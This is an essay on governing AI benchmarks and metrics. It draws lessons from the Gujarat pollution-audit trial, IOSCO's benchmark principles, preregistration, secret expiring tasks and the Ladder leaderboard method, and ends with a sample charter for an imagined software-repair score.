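In 1995 farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for failing to stop industry from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But the plants, the auditors and the regulator all thought the reports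 were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned by lot. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500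 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also rechecked some plants in the old system without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the rechecks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the rechecked readings.

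Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a pollutant was within its limit. In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the new rules and not from better auditors.

The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so for small violations. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty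 plants in the old system account for much of it. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the estimate.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, but they argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant could still choose its auditor, the auditor's wish to be hired again could undermine the rechecks. If nobody rechecked, a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped.

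Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, but 3ie found that the on-site rechecks had not begun by 2019. Possible reasons include a lack of money or staff and the influence of existing auditors. The trial therefore doesn't show that Gujarat's statewide system works as well as the one the researchers tested.

### A lottery with very few tickets

An AI version would have to work with only a few laboratories and evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, so an auditor couldn't count on seeing the same plant again. With three evaluators, each would expect to be assigned to every laboratory again soon, and would have some reason to stay on good terms with it. An evaluator also needs time to learn a laboratory's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive, so a lottery every two years may suit AI better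 than one for each model.

Laboratories could pay fixed amounts into a common fund, and an outside body could assign evaluators by lottery. Senators Franken and Wicker proposed something similar for credit ratings. The body would need legal powers, or buyers who insisted on its reports, because a laboratory that disliked its assigned evaluator could otherwise leave the scheme. It would also have to guarantee evaluators access to the models.

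When an evaluator writes few reports, it would be better for a second team to repeat a fifth of the tasks in every report than to repeat one whole report in five. If an evaluator writes three reports a year and each has a one-in-five chance of being repeated, there is a 51 per cent chance that nobody rechecks the evaluator all year. If the evaluator had falsified 10 of the 200 results in a report, a second team that repeated 40 tasks at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

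This works for a programming task, which another team can run again. A judgement that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer is harder to recheck. A second team could read the same evidence and reach its own conclusion, but that would take nearly as much work as the original assessment, and a disagreement wouldn't show which team was wrong.

### Duties for the owner of a number

A metric's owner can also distort it, as the World Bank's managers did with Doing Business. After the LIBOR scandal, securities regulators wrote the 19 rules in IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), which translate fairly easily into duties for the owner of an AI metric.

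| Subject of the principle | Failure it addresses | Duty for the owner of an AI metric |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | The owner favours a customer or investor | Publish payments, free services and shareholdings that link it to laboratories, and never tie staff pay to scores |
| Method | Staff use discretion that nobody can see | Publish the scoring rule, the reasons for it, its limits and the part that judgement plays in each result |
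| Changes | The owner alters the rules to suit somebody | Define a major change in advance, give notice, and publish comments and replies |
| Conduct of those who submit data | Laboratories send in only good results | Encourage laboratories to submit everything relevant and discourage them from withdrawing midway |
| Complaints | Errors stay uncorrected | Have someone who didn't work on the result investigate, and keep the records for five years |
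| Audit | The owner departs from its own method | Appoint an independent auditor to check this regularly |
| Transition | People go on using a number that no longer works | Write a plan for ending the metric, including a period when the old and new versions run side by side |

IOSCO adds that if an owner's shareholders create a conflict of interest, an independent oversight group should include a range of users and data providers to counterbalance it. Arena's investors also own shares in companies it ranks, so an oversight group for Arena might include small developers and businesses that buy AI models.

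These duties take staff time, and auditors charge fees. IOSCO wants the duties to be proportionate, so a small organisation that can't separate two jobs may instead explain why and describe how it manages the risk. Each owner should publish a yearly statement on how far it complies. A nonprofit of METR's size could meet several of the duties just by writing down what it already does.

There is little evidence that the principles reduce manipulation. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO reports on review of implementation of principles for financial benchmarks* (2015) notes that IOSCO reviewed a sample of benchmark owners and found a "significant market reaction". That is evidence that owners took notice, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks became more honest. Governance also can't make up for missing data. IOSCO says a benchmark should rest on real transactions in an active market, but in LIBOR's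 case no conflict-of-interest policy could supply loans that banks had stopped making. Similarly, an oversight committee couldn't make up for METR's shortage of measured human times on long tasks. METR would have to pay more people to do them.

### Registering every attempt

Registration would show when a laboratory has tested many versions in private and published only the best. Before each test, the laboratory would file the date, the purpose and a digital fingerprint of the model (a short code that changes if anyone alters the model). The metric's owner would later publish every result, or at least the number of attempts. Readers of the Llama 4 announcement could then have known that Meta had tested 27 versions.

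Vivalt's *On Benchmarks* proposes similar rules for social scientists. Researchers would report which benchmarks they considered, which they used, why they left out the others, and every check that affected their final method. Vivalt compares this to the practice of registering a study's design in advance, but doesn't test whether such reporting works for benchmarks.

There is some evidence from medicine that registering outcomes in advance reduces gaming. In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers began to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 found one. Other things in medicine changed over those years, but it is hard to explain a drop from 57 to 8 per cent unless researchers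 also had fewer chances to pick a flattering result.

Registration could reveal a company's product plans, so the owner might keep entries sealed until the model's release or for six months, whichever is shorter. Registration also covers only tests that the owner runs, so a laboratory can still try 50 versions on its own copy of a public benchmark without telling anyone. Vivalt expects some researchers to move to subjects with no benchmarks, and a laboratory could similarly advertise abilities that nobody else measures.

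### Secret tasks with an expiry date

Registration doesn't help if a model has already seen the answers. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how a task loses its value with a simple formula:

usefulness = *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the task's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* is the task's exposure, from 0 for a fully secret task to 1 for one that every developer has prepared for. The function *φ* is highest when difficulty matches ability, because a task that every model passes or every model fails doesn't distinguish between them. A task of ideal difficulty with an exposure of one half is therefore half as useful as a fully secret one.

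Esposito and Zhang conclude that a benchmark's owner should hide the live tasks but publish its procedures, including who writes the tasks, how it checks them and when it replaces them. They assume the effects of openness and don't measure them, but the contamination of SWE-bench Verified is good evidence that publishing live tasks does harm. There is less evidence that publishing procedures makes a benchmark more accurate.

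Secrecy also makes a test's faults harder to find. OpenAI could find the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them, but outsiders can't inspect a hidden test. An owner that hides its tasks should therefore let an auditor read them in confidence. It also has to protect them from theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Testing a model also sends the tasks to whoever runs it. For open models, METR therefore uses only hosting companies that agree to keep no data from its private tasks.

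A metric's owner has to keep replacing tasks because exposure builds up. Esposito and Zhang expect this to get more expensive as models improve, since fewer people can write problems that the best models fail. In their pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for this kind of work, the premium over people's main jobs was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the claim that such experts are scarce, but a difference in pay between tasks doesn't show that the cost rises over time.

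Eventually, retiring a benchmark makes more sense than repairing it. Vivalt suggests that a benchmark on which most methods do well can remain as a minimum standard, as long as nobody treats a high score as evidence of leading performance. A benchmark's owner should write a retirement rule early, such as a commitment to stop publishing comparisons once two models solve 90 per cent of the tasks. By the time the benchmark needs retiring, its owner may depend on it for publicity and funding, and will find it much easier to add another exception than to stop.

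### The Ladder

Hidden answers can also leak through scores. In a contest with thousands of yes-or-no questions, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject can submit hundreds of random answer sheets, keep those that score above 50 per cent, and build a final sheet from the majority answer to each question. Each sheet kept has slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages, so the final sheet climbs the leaderboard.

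*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) simulated this attack on the kind of leaderboard used by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The attacker's score kept rising on the 4,000 hidden answers used for the leaderboard, but the same entries did no better than chance on 8,000 other answers. Kaggle avoids this problem in its final rankings by using answers that the public leaderboard never uses, but the public leaderboard can still mislead people during the contest.

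Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell contestants less. Their method, called the Ladder, works like this:

1. The organiser picks a step size, *η*.
2. When an entry arrives, the organiser measures its error rate on the hidden answers.
3. If the error rate is lower than the last published one by more than *η*, the organiser publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*.
4. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old rate again.

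With a step size of one percentage point, six entries from one contestant might go as follows.

| Entry | Measured error | Last published error | Improvement | Newly published error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4 | none | first entry | 30 |
| 2 | 29.6 | 30 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 30 | 0.8 | 30 |
| 4 | 28.3 | 30 | 1.7 | 28 |
| 5 | 27.4 | 28 | 0.6 | 28 |
| 6 | 26.8 | 28 | 1.2 | 27 |

The contestant never learns that entries 2, 3 and 5 did slightly better than the ones before them, and the attack relies on knowing about such small differences.

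With *k* entries and *n* hidden answers, the attack can create an error on an ordinary leaderboard that grows with √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's worst error grows only with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*. If the number of entries rises from 100 to 10,000, √(*k*/*n*) grows tenfold, while the cube root of log(*k*)/*n* grows by only about 26%.

A fixed step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets its own. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of questions and *s* is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between two entries' results. If two entries get different results on 16 per cent of questions, *s* is about 0.4, and the improvement has to exceed 0.6 percentage points on a test of 4,000 questions but 2.6 points on a set of 228 tasks like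 METR's. The Ladder is therefore much less informative on the small sets of long tasks that evaluators now need.

The Ladder did little harm in a realistic test. Blum and Hardt used it to rerun a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 entries from 200 teams, and the only change in the final top ten was that sixth and eighth place swapped. But contestants had barely exploited the original leaderboard, so the test shows that the Ladder can preserve an honest ranking but gives little evidence of how well it stops real cheats.

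The guarantee also assumes the organiser knows which entries come from the same contestant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden answers must grow in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant controls. If a laboratory's 27 variants each had their own Ladder, the organiser would need about 27 times as much test data for the same accuracy, so it should register them all under one name. The Ladder doesn't help if a laboratory already has the answers or trains a model on thousands of similar problems.

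### What to print beside the score

Ranks exaggerate small differences by making each entry look meaningfully better than the one below it. When Blum and Hardt compared the ten best entries in the photo contest on fresh data, they could distinguish only the eighth and ninth from the first after correcting for multiple comparisons.

An owner can publish ranges or sort models into bands instead. Bands are easy to read, and the World Bank uses them in B-READY, but they have cutoffs. Gujarat's auditors clustered their readings just below a legal limit, and a laboratory would have the same reason to push a model just over the cutoff for the top band. Ranges avoid this problem, but people leave them out when they repeat a number, as Thompson did with METR's. An owner could make the range harder to omit by giving only the range in its headline, for example "between 5 and 66 hours" for Claude Opus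 4.6.

The owner should also list invalid uses beside the score. METR does this on its results page, explaining that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate every job. Vivalt wants every benchmark to come with a statement of the subject, population and period it covers. Such statements take almost no effort to write, but they don't prevent all mistakes. METR published its page in February 2026, and the New York Times still misdescribed the horizon in April.

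Another option is to publish several measures, so that a laboratory can't succeed by concentrating on one. But METR's chart is valuable partly because investors, journalists and officials all look at the same line. With five lines, each of them could choose the one that supported what they already believed. Business schools choose among rankings in a similar way, as bond issuers did among rival credit raters.

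If different organisations publish measures separately, a laboratory can pick its best result to advertise and ignore the rest. A single owner can prevent this by always publishing the same few measures together. It could, for example, print a well-known capability score next to two or three others, such as cost and the rate of harmful mistakes, without averaging them. Independent rival metrics are still useful as a check. METR's finding that progress had sped up was more credible because Epoch AI's index, which uses different tests, showed it too.

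### Scores that start a review

A regulator can reduce the pressure on a score by making less depend on it. If a model with a score of 70 needs a licence and one with 69 doesn't, a single point may be worth millions of dollars, which puts pressure on both the laboratory and the evaluator. Officials could instead treat a score of 70 as a reason to look at other evidence before they decide anything. The EU's compute threshold works a little like this, because a developer can contest the presumption of risk and the Commission can act on models below the threshold.

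If a score at or above a fixed threshold triggers an expensive review, a laboratory has a reason to keep its models just under that threshold. Suppose a review costs a laboratory $2 million. If officials review every model that scores 70 or higher and none below, a drop from 70 to 69 saves the full $2 million. If they also review a random fifth of the models below 70, the drop saves an expected $1.6 million. But if the chance of a review rises by two percentage points with each point of the score, the same drop saves an expected $40,000. The drawbacks are that laboratories would not know in advance whether they face a review, and officials would spend some of their time on harmless models.

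No government has tested such a scheme on AI. In Gujarat, more honest audits mainly changed the behaviour of industrial plants that expected severe punishment, so a review without consequences would probably not make a laboratory more careful.

### What METR and Arena have adopted

Both organisations already use several of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | METR's time horizon | Arena's leaderboard |
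|---|---|---|
| Independent funding | Takes no money from laboratories, but uses their models free of charge | Sells evaluations to laboratories it ranks |
| Full reporting | Publishes any estimate it trusts once the model is public, but chooses which models to measure | Marks scores from anonymous tests as preliminary, but doesn't publish every private result |
| Fresh tests | Keeps many tasks private and added longer ones in January 2026 | Gets new prompts from visitors and discards most copies of very common ones |
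| Record of changes | Shows results from the old and new task sets and keeps a dated log | Publishes a changelog and has promised a list of retired models |
| Uncertainty | Publishes ranges and warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable | Shows a margin of error with each rating |

METR's promise to publish any estimate it trusts helps protect against selective disclosure, because a laboratory can't have a bad result dropped. METR's choice of models can still affect the overall picture, and it warns readers that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable ones. It also tries out its software on a small set of tasks before the main test, so that its adjustments for each model don't inflate the final score.

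In March 2026, METR publicly corrected an error in its statistical method that had affected its measurements. But its results page, as updated in May, mentions no complaints procedure, regular outside audit or rule for retiring the time horizon. METR could add all three without changing how it tests models.

Arena has done more to stop a laboratory from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but it still sets no limit on private variants.

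### A charter for an imaginary metric

Suppose a new nonprofit wants to publish a Repair Score, the percentage of real software faults a model can fix without help. Its charter might read as follows.

1. **Meaning.** The score covers faults that take a skilled programmer about four hours to fix. It doesn't measure safety or show how many programmers a company can replace.
2. **Money.** Laboratories supply at most half the budget, in fixed shares. Governments and large buyers of AI supply the rest. The nonprofit sells laboratories nothing, and its staff hold no shares in them.
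3. **Assignment.** Every two years, a public lottery assigns each laboratory one of three evaluation teams. After every official test, another team repeats 80 of the 400 tasks.
4. **Registration.** A laboratory registers each version before testing it and may test three versions in private before a release. The nonprofit publishes the number of private tests.
5. **Tasks.** The nonprofit writes 400 new tasks a year. They serve for one year in official tests and one year in private tests, and then it publishes them.
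6. **Feedback.** In private tests, a laboratory learns its new score only if it beats its previous best by more than two points.
7. **Publication.** The nonprofit gives a range and no rank. It always prints the cost per repair and the rate of harmful side effects beside the score.
8. **Changes.** The nonprofit gives 60 days' notice of a major change, answers comments in public, and runs the old and new versions together for six months.
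9. **Complaints and audit.** Someone who didn't work on the test answers each complaint within 30 days. An outside auditor reads the secret tasks and publishes a report every year.
10. **Retirement.** The nonprofit stops comparing models when two of them score above 90 per cent, or when it can no longer pay for new tasks.

For example, a laboratory whose best private score is 58 might register three new versions, which score 59, 61 and 62. The nonprofit reports 58 for the first, because the gain is only one point. It reports 61 for the second and again for the third, which gains only one more point. The laboratory releases the third version, which takes the official test on 400 tasks that the laboratory's models have never seen. It solves 60 per cent of them, and the public page shows a range of 55 to 65 and a record of three private tests. Any luck that helped the laboratory choose this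 version doesn't carry over to the official score, because the tasks are different.

The tasks would be the main expense. If two programmers try each one to make sure it is fair, 400 four-hour tasks take 3,200 hours of skilled work a year, or roughly a million dollars at the rates METR's kind of testing requires. That is a lot for a nonprofit that refuses to sell anything to laboratories, though it is little compared with what they spend on training.

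The charter also can't stop a laboratory from training on thousands of similar faults, which could raise the score far more than it improves the model's other abilities. If a laboratory refuses to take part, the nonprofit can buy ordinary access to its released models and test those, just as US News kept ranking the law schools that had stopped sending it data. Testing a model that the laboratory uses only internally would require either the laboratory's consent or a law requiring access.
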